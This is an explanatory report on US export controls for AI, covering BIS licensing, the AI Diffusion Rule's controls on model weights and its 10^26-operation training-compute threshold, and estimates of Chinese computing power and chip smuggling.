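# Should US Export Controls on AI Be Built on the Chip Controls, and What Has Washington Signalled?

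## What do US export controls restrict, and which parts of AI can they reach?

Export controls are government restrictions on what people and companies may send to other countries. They cover physical goods as well as software and technical knowledge, which can leave a country by email or in somebody's head. The United States used them during the Cold War to keep its technology from rivals, and since October 2022 it has used them to limit China's access to the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Officials, companies and researchers have argued since then over whether to extend the controls to AI models, the programs developers train on those chips.

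Three departments administer US export controls. The Treasury runs economic sanctions against particular countries, companies and people. The State Department licenses weapons exports. The Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which are commercial products that also have military uses. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law-journal study, places commercial AI under Commerce.

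### The rules and the licence

Congress gave the Commerce Department its present export control powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses those powers to write the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decide on licence applications and pursue violators. Other parts of the government also influence the controls, and sometimes have the most influence. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Following Executive Order 14434, federal documents now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence".

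According to *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ECRA's aims include human rights and democracy as well as military security. The statute also states Congress's view that controls coordinated with allies generally work better over time than American controls alone. It limits Commerce's discretion too. When Commerce considers a control on an emerging technology, it must weigh how far the technology has developed abroad, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. Cremean argues that agencies have held back from substantial controls on AI software because many such controls would not work.

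The basic export control is the licence requirement. A company must get permission from BIS before it ships a given item to a given buyer, and officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. How strict the requirement is depends on the review policy that BIS attaches. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant can overcome a strong default against the sale, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026 BIS kept the licence requirement for some advanced chips but moved them from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for exporters that meet security, testing and production conditions, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

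Approval rates are a poor guide to what a licence requirement does, because they omit sales for which companies never seek a licence. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez, who then ran BIS, disputed the claim that his bureau approved 95% of licences for China. He put the figure closer to 67% and added that companies do not bother to apply when they know BIS will refuse.

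Companies that export without a required licence can face large penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over machines they had assembled in South Korea and re-exported without licences. The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, the most the statute allows.

### How an item comes under control

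The most familiar way to control an export is to put it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a listed item needs a licence usually depends on its destination, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups. The most important group for AI is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

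BIS can also control exports to a country because of the risk that goods will be sent on from there to restricted buyers. It cited this risk when it extended the chip licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For AI chips, the requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where it is located, so a supplier needs a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country, just as it would to sell to the parent in Shanghai.

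An American item that is not on the control list may still need a licence because of its end use or end user. BIS names many of the restricted users on its Entity List, to which it added 143 names in 2025. BIS can still license the sale of a less advanced tool to a listed company, so Estevez objected to calling the list a "blacklist". Exporters have to find out who their customers are. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 and faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures over sales to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS said Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was.

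BIS can also restrict exports without issuing a public rule. It can send one company an "is-informed letter", telling it that it needs a licence for named items. The letter does not bind that company's competitors. Commerce did this in June 2026 with two models from the AI developer Anthropic (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Two legal doctrines extend the idea of an export beyond shipping goods abroad. Under the first, called the deemed export, the law treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa opens controlled source code in California, the law counts that as an export to China.

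The other doctrine is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to items made abroad with US technology or software. Estevez gave the example of a chip that a Chinese company designs and orders from TSMC, the large Taiwanese manufacturer. Even if the chip never enters the United States, TSMC needs a US licence to sell it to the Chinese designer, because TSMC makes it with US technology. At the same event, Emily Kilcrease of CNAS reminded Estevez that such measures had caused friction with allies before. He answered that countries with similar controls could be exempted. Washington needed the cooperation of some of those countries anyway, because Japanese and Dutch companies make much of the leading chipmaking equipment.

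### Five routes to a foreign user

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of "closed-weight" models keep the file to themselves, while "open-weight" models are available for anyone to download. American AI capability can therefore reach a user abroad as hardware, a file, or an online service, and the law treats these very differently.

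| Route | What the user receives | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Hardware for training and running models | Licence needed for China and some other destinations |
| Renting chips | Computing power over the internet | Controlled at large scale for Chinese companies, since November |
| Receiving closed weights | The model file | No list entry; end-use and end-user rules remain |
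| Using a model over the internet | The model's output | No general licence requirement |
| Downloading open weights | The model file | Outside the controls |

US export controls have far more rules for chip sales than for any other part of AI, but a US licence does not guarantee a sale. Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to buy the H200, a powerful processor from the American chip designer Nvidia. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in storage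 in Hong Kong.

For many years, renting was the obvious way around the chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A data centre outside China could therefore rent to a Chinese customer chips that nobody could ship to that customer without a licence, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by requiring a licence to export chips that the exporter knows will serve a data centre renting at large scale to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It does not cover smaller rentals. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents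 the new requirement as "a logical extension of existing controls".

Closed weights are a file, and sending a file abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. In January 2025, BIS gave them their own entry on the control list, 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) summarises. BIS never enforced the scheme, and it removed the entry on 19 November 2026. A developer sending weights to a trusted partner abroad no longer has a weights-specific rule to consult. It still has to check who the partner is and what the partner intends to do, because end-use and end-user controls apply to American items even if they have no list entry.

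The law is harder to apply when someone abroad uses a model over the internet, because the weights stay on a computer in the United States and the user receives only text. Offering software for download abroad is an export, but BIS has historically taken the view that hosting it on a US server for foreigners to use is not, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that reading, an ordinary chatbot subscription falls outside the controls. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic seems to conflict with that view, since it required a licence for any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, but it was an order to one company about two models and did not change the general position.

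Export controls can barely reach open weights. The EAR exclude published software and technology, and the AI Diffusion Rule covered only closed weights. Even if BIS changed the law, enforcement would be difficult because, as Khawam points out, developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A licence requirement relies on a seller who must get permission before supplying the item, and there is no such seller once strangers have copied a file thousands of times. BIS would have to act before publication or control something else that users still need.

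### The chip controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed controls aimed at China on advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking items. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2023) later revised the rule. The controls covered the highest-end chips for AI and supercomputers; the tools for making logic chips at 14 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean newer technology) and comparably advanced memory; the parts that China would need to build such tools itself; and help from Americans on the production lines. They did not cover older kinds of chip, such as those for washing machines and car airbags. Estevez explained the choice of chips partly by their uses, from precision-guided weapons to the AI that Beijing was already using to suppress its own population. He also cited American leverage, since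 the United States alone made the eleven or so tools it had listed, whereas stopping a US firm from selling something "ubiquitous in the world" would achieve nothing. BIS has since given a more direct reason, that large amounts of computing power can train and run models useful for weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. It reinforced the controls in October 2023, as *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (BIS) records, and added further foreign direct product rules through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024). The controls have mostly tightened, "albeit in fits and starts", as Morrison Foerster put it, though they were eased in January 2026.

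### Two questions to keep apart

Whether the United States should control model weights, or access to models, depends on what a control would deny to whom, what it would cost American companies and their customers, and whether the same capability is available elsewhere. What Washington has said it will control is on record in speeches, plans, rules and letters.

Entry 4E091 shows how far the text of the regulations can differ from announced policy. BIS listed model weights in January 2025 and announced that May that it would rescind the rule, but it took another eighteen months to delete the text. During that time, anyone who looked up the regulations would have found a control on weights and needed to know about the announcement to disregard it, and neither source would have shown whether controlling weights was a good idea.

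## How can a control on AI models be built on chip controls?

A control on AI models can borrow from the chip controls in three ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put models under the same licensing system, with an entry on the control list, a licence requirement and the same groups of countries. It can attach conditions about models to the sale of chips. Or it can use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need a licence. A government can use any of these without the others. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied the licensing system to two named models, and a condition on chip buyers can restrict what they train even if no model is on the control list. BIS combined all three in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

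### Machinery, conditions and a yardstick

The legal structure of the chip controls was the easiest part to reuse for AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), put model weights in the control list's category for computers. BIS gave the same official reason for controlling weights as for chips ("regional stability") and let exporters of either use one new licence exception. It described limits on large clusters of chips anywhere in the world as a "logical extension" of its earlier controls, and used nearly the same phrase for rented chips in November 2026. But rules designed for hardware suit files less well, because a thief can copy stolen weights without limit, while a smuggler has only the chips he smuggled. BIS accepted that after even one diversion it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading.

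Conditions on chip sales work differently, because they let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict what buyers do after delivery. In its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, BIS required buyers to screen their customers so that prohibited parties could not use the chips remotely. Exporters had to list remote users from China and seven other places, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States. Beyond who uses the chips, the AI Diffusion Rule also covered what people train on them. Under the regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a chip buyer in a partner country had to promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside the partner countries for training a controlled model, unless BIS gave permission. Such promises bind only buyers who need American chips, and BIS has to be able to check them.

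Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, links the model to chips because only someone who owns or rents a great many chips can reach a high count. Developers of large models also fix a compute budget before they start training, so they can tell in advance whether a model will need a licence. BIS set the licensing threshold at 10^26 operations.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

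BIS started with what a developer needs to have a working model. The design is often public, and competitors can frequently work out the rest of the code. The weights are much harder to get, because they come only from months of training on thousands of advanced chips. BIS reasoned that a country with neither the chips nor the weights could not obtain the most advanced models, so it required a licence to export either one anywhere in the world. It then relaxed the requirement according to where the recipient was based.

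| Recipient | Advanced chips | Weights of controlled models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence, once the buyer had certified how it would use them | No licence, if stored under set security conditions |
| Most other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland | Small orders free; larger ones up to a national cap | Presumption of denial |
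| Arms-embargoed countries, including China, and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The licence exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. A French company's data centre in Brazil could receive controlled weights under the exception, but a Brazilian company's data centre in France could not.

The caps applied to the middle group. BIS stated them in "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers were then using, scores about 16,000 if it does 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. On that basis, a single buyer could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and a country could receive about 49,000 under ordinary licences between 2025 and 2027. BIS could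 double the national figure if the country's government gave security assurances. Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would refuse further applications.

Data-centre operators that passed a BIS inspection of their ownership, security and customers could have far more. Their allowance in each country rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 317,000 in 2027, which BIS calculated would keep them roughly twelve months behind the largest training clusters. American operators with worldwide approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could place no more than a quarter outside the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one non-partner country.

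The entry for weights, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS said it chose this threshold because requiring licences for smaller models would have achieved little, since their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. It also said government experts expected models of the next size up to make activities that threaten national security, such as developing biological weapons, much easier. In one place, the preamble describes a presumption of denial for every licence application, but under the regulation it applied only to recipients headquartered outside the partner countries.

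Two kinds of access stayed open. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet, because BIS restricted only where the model file was located. BIS also waived the deemed export requirement for permanent employees of companies from the United States and its partners. An American developer could therefore let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with controlled weights without a licence under this entry.

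### Open models and fine-tuning

BIS exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and concluded that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks "for now". A developer could therefore publish its weights for everyone, including Chinese military laboratories, but needed a licence to send the same weights privately to a company in India. BIS was relying on developers to keep their strongest models closed for commercial reasons.

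It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free. The regulation expressed this in operations too. Officials would estimate how many operations it would take to train a model that matched the best published model on widely used benchmarks, and any closed model trained with fewer was exempt. If C stands for that estimate, the working threshold was

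**whichever is larger: 10^26 or C.**

If C, the number of operations needed to match the best open model, was 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 needed no licence. The threshold rose as open models improved, without BIS having to amend the rule. But C depends on whose training methods one assumes. A laboratory with better algorithms can match the same open model with fewer operations, so its estimate of C might be below 10^26, too low to raise the threshold.

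Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. For closed models, BIS added the operations used in fine-tuning to the model's training total. For open models, it gave an allowance so that a company could download a published model and adapt it privately without bringing it under control. The allowance was 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of C, whichever was larger. Suppose the best open model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and C is also 9 × 10^25, which makes the allowance 2.25 × 10^25. A company that added 2 × 10^25 would have a private model with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, above the control threshold but exempt because the added training is within the allowance. If it added 3 × 10^25, it would exceed the allowance and need a licence to send the model abroad.

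### Foreign models and stored weights

BIS used a foreign direct product rule to extend the control to models that no American had worked on. The same device lets it control a chip made in Taiwan with American tools. BIS treated a data centre as a plant, the controlled chips inside as a major component, and the weights as the plant's product. Suppose an Indian company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Mumbai. Its weights would have fallen under US jurisdiction, and the company would have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial, to send them to an Indonesian partner. The licence exception would have let it send them to a French company with adequate security. Further training or compression on other hardware would not have removed the control. The rule would not have covered a model trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction.

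The data-centre approvals went further and restricted the training itself. Without BIS's permission, an approved operator could not train a controlled model outside the partner countries or rent chips to a company from outside them for that purpose. It could fine-tune an existing controlled model there, using up to a quarter as many operations as the original training. American cloud companies faced no such ban, but they were warned to ask any customer from outside the partner countries that was training a model above the threshold whether it planned to export the weights. If it did, they were to make sure somebody applied for a licence.

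Operators storing weights abroad under the exception had to meet security standards by January 2026. The data centre had to satisfy the US government's requirements for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems and undergo a yearly outside audit. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm with a fifteen-minute response. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. The weights had to be stored on machines that no other organisation used.

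BIS also required operators to cap the output rate of every connection through which someone might reach the weights. If the cap would let the whole file leak within six months, the connection could offer only a narrow, reviewed set of functions, such as answering users' questions. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. These are the rule's most concrete provisions for protecting a model, and they would have worked the same way whatever measure BIS had used to decide which models needed them.

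### Who could reach 10^26 operations?

The number of developers the line would cover depends on how many chips it takes to cross it. We again assume that an H100 can do 10^15 operations a second, and that it averages 40% of that speed in training because chips wait for data and for each other. One chip then does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

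| H100s in use | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 1,700 (one buyer's licence-free allowance for a year) | About 1,700 |
| 10,000 | About 290 |
| 49,000 (one country's whole cap for 2025–27) | About 59 |
| 100,000 | About 29 |

The entry was no concern for a university or small company with a few hundred chips. A company with 10,000 would need most of a year to reach the 10^26 threshold, although few developers would want to spend that long on one model. A company with 100,000 could reach it in a month. Companies can also rent chips, which is why BIS wrote conditions for cloud providers. The table also shows that, despite the national caps, a country could have reached the threshold in two months by putting its whole allocation in one cluster. Outside the approved data centres, BIS was therefore relying on the export licence for the finished weights.

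Chips have become much more plentiful since. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that collects data on AI development, estimated that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Ten thousand is less than a thousandth of that. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer with a constant share of the world's chips could reach a fixed compute threshold in less than a third of the time it needed a year earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the capacity the industry has added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. But a tenth of the world's stock is still more than a million H100-equivalents, and one Chinese developer would need only a small part of it to train a model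 above 10^26.

When BIS published the rule, no publicly known model was above the line. The first in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok-3, released the following month, which Epoch put at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Epoch estimated OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the line. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That range spans the line, so an outsider could not have said whether Claude Opus 4 needed a licence. By December 2026 the highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch's figures.

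There is no reliable count of the models trained with more than 10^26 operations today. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one), and a median of 235 by 2030. It counts only well-known models and treats all versions built on one large training run as a single model, so a regulator would probably face more. Developers have also become more secretive. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading ones. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028.

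### Is training compute the right yardstick?

BIS chose the number of operations used to train a model as a "reasonable proxy" for what the model can do, based on evidence that models of the same design generally perform better when trained with more operations. The proxy is less reliable when designs change, as they do over time.

Better algorithms get the same performance from fewer operations. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in January 2027, and its developer could send the weights anywhere without a licence under the entry. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch often estimates it from benchmark scores. It declined to do so for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because, as a newer model, it had probably needed less compute than its scores suggested. Efficiency also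 differs between developers at any one time, and BIS remarked that proprietary algorithms gave closed developers more capability for the same computation. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. That is weaker evidence of algorithmic progress, since cheaper chips lower prices too.

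Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, opens a wider gap. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the operations. BIS counted the operations used to train the small model but excluded the "collection and curation" of training data, which seems to leave out the operations the large model used to write the answers. A company could therefore have trained a controlled model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distilled it into an uncontrolled one with 10^25.

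A model can also improve after training. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they tend to do better when the user gives them more computing power, none of which counts towards a training threshold. Epoch does not estimate the training compute of such models from their scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold. The capacity to run models in this way is growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

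The usual count of training operations does not adjust for the length of the numbers used. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, for example, counts an operation on short, imprecise numbers the same as one on longer numbers. AI chips typically handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can reach 10^26 operations in about half the time shown in the table above. The chip controls do adjust for this, because total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers.

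Exporters can count the operations used to train a model from their own records, so they do not need estimates like Epoch's, which are based on benchmark scores and are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Testing models for dangerous abilities instead would also have problems. BIS would have to choose the tests, keep them up to date and make sure that developers did not train their models to fail them, and it could run the tests only once a model existed. A count of operations can serve as an easy first filter, after which officials look at the particular model and recipient.

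They can also reply that better algorithms help every developer, including those with the most chips. If a small laboratory can match last year's best model with a quarter of the operations, a large one can use the same methods at full scale and stay ahead. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so the strongest models each year are still likely to be among those trained with the most operations.

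The strength of that reply depends on the control's purpose. If Washington wants to keep the most advanced models of the day out of rivals' hands, training compute is a reasonable measure, provided that BIS raises the threshold as the frontier moves. If it wants to stop a particular dangerous ability from spreading, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the measure fails over time, because training a model with that ability takes fewer and fewer operations while the ability remains as dangerous. BIS gave both reasons for choosing 10^26 operations. The rule allowed the threshold to rise with the frontier, at least as far as open models did, but BIS would have had to amend the rule to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. It did say that it would consider better measures as they became available.

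### How the entry for weights disappeared

The main provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, so in practice no exporter has had to comply with them. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that this announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that nothing validly excused companies from complying with it.

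As Morrison Foerster point out, when BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it kept the licence exception for companies that make and assemble chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, both of which concern hardware.

The deletion of entry 4E091 left none of the scheme's controls on models in force. The licence requirement for weights, the product rule for models trained abroad and the limits on training for foreign customers applied only to models that the entry described. BIS can still use its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips, but to control weights as a class again, it would have to write a new entry and decide which models it covers.

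## Have the chip controls worked well enough to build on?

China has obtained only about a tenth of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and the chip controls are one of the main reasons. Yet in December 2026 the best Chinese models were only a few months behind the best American ones. This small gap suggests that the controls may be a poor base for further restrictions, but Chinese companies have also used far more computing power than the controls were meant to leave them. Some of it came from smuggled chips, and some from chips they rented in other countries. Such renting was generally legal until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted it in November 2026.

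### How much computing power does China have?

Epoch AI's figure of a tenth comes mainly from customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, mounting the bare silicon so that it can go into a computer, and researchers can follow the shipments from there. Epoch AI then adds the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the data by 何 (2026), puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips. The two percentages imply that an average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of one elsewhere, partly because export rules keep the strongest chips out. The American lead is still growing, as the United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% over the period since 2022.

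Customs data show where a chip is, but its user may be in another country. Chips in a Malaysian data centre count towards Malaysia's total even if Alibaba rents them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates that try to include such access. One analyst added up chip shipments, reports of smuggling, domestic production and Chinese use of Western cloud services, and got the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. A colleague then estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need for their work and got 2.8 million. The second estimate is only weak support for the first, because the colleague already knew the earlier figure and admitted to a good deal of guesswork.

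Chinese factories can't yet make up for the chips China can't buy. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) compare Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, by multiplying the number of chips each company makes by their speed. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On these figures, Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. This comparison somewhat overstates China's shortage, because Nvidia supplies customers all over the world.

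The controls limit both how fast Huawei's chips are and how many it can make. SMIC, which makes them, can't pack circuits as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese-made equivalents of these machines until after 2030. Huawei also depends on foreign memory chips. Without them, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei is trying to compensate by making bigger chips, which cost more and have more defects, and by wiring up to 8,192 of them into one system, where distant chips exchange data more slowly than neighbouring ones. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

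Satellite images give a rough check on these figures that does not depend on trade records or company plans. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. One campus cannot show how much computing power China has in total, but this does suggest that Chinese developers would struggle to train the very largest models in one place on Chinese chips.

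The controls on chipmaking equipment have the clearest record of success. Only a few companies make the machines, which are hard to smuggle unnoticed because they are enormous and need regular servicing. AI chips are harder to control, so their record is more mixed. Model weights are the hardest of the three to control because they are easy to copy.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China and comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, then had. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from the chips that went missing from legitimate trade and from the chips on sale in China.

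Epoch AI collected allegations of chip smuggling from criminal indictments and news investigations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated reports and for undiscovered smuggling. The second adjustment matters far more. Epoch AI assumed that reporters and investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the smuggled chips, with a median of 25%, a figure it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After both adjustments, its median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

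Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of its chips. But Nvidia later announced that it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips reached China.

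For the chips on sale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and American newspapers found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Their sales are much less certain, so Epoch AI used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each dealer, and more for the months in 2025 when Washington had blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. After allowing for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI got a median of about 700,000 with this method.

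CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst had extended that work to 2025. The table converts all three estimates to H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
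| Total to end of 2025 | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the dealers from CNAS. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest and fastest chips.

Trade data are also consistent with chips being smuggled to China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *No Red Flags*, a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026), gives a larger total. It puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts,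 measured by the electricity they use. That would be enough for roughly a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Much of that difference has an innocent explanation, as they acknowledge. China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it was shipped, and the customs category includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. Stronger evidence is that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its 1.5-gigawatt total to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check that figure.

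All these methods point to large-scale smuggling, though none can estimate the number to within a factor of two. The controls still raise the price buyers pay. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and in one alleged case chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Chinese companies would have no reason to pay so much if they could get all the chips they wanted.

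### What does the gap between models show?

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. He used scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Neither comparison covers models that companies have not released, so the gap between the strongest American and Chinese systems could be larger or smaller.

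Benchmark scores can't show whether four years of controls have widened the American lead in models, which is only three months. We would need to know how large the lead would have been if China could have bought any chip it liked, and nobody can observe that. Chinese developers might have drawn level or moved ahead, which would mean the controls have had a real effect, or they might have been three months behind anyway, which would mean the controls have done nothing for the American lead.

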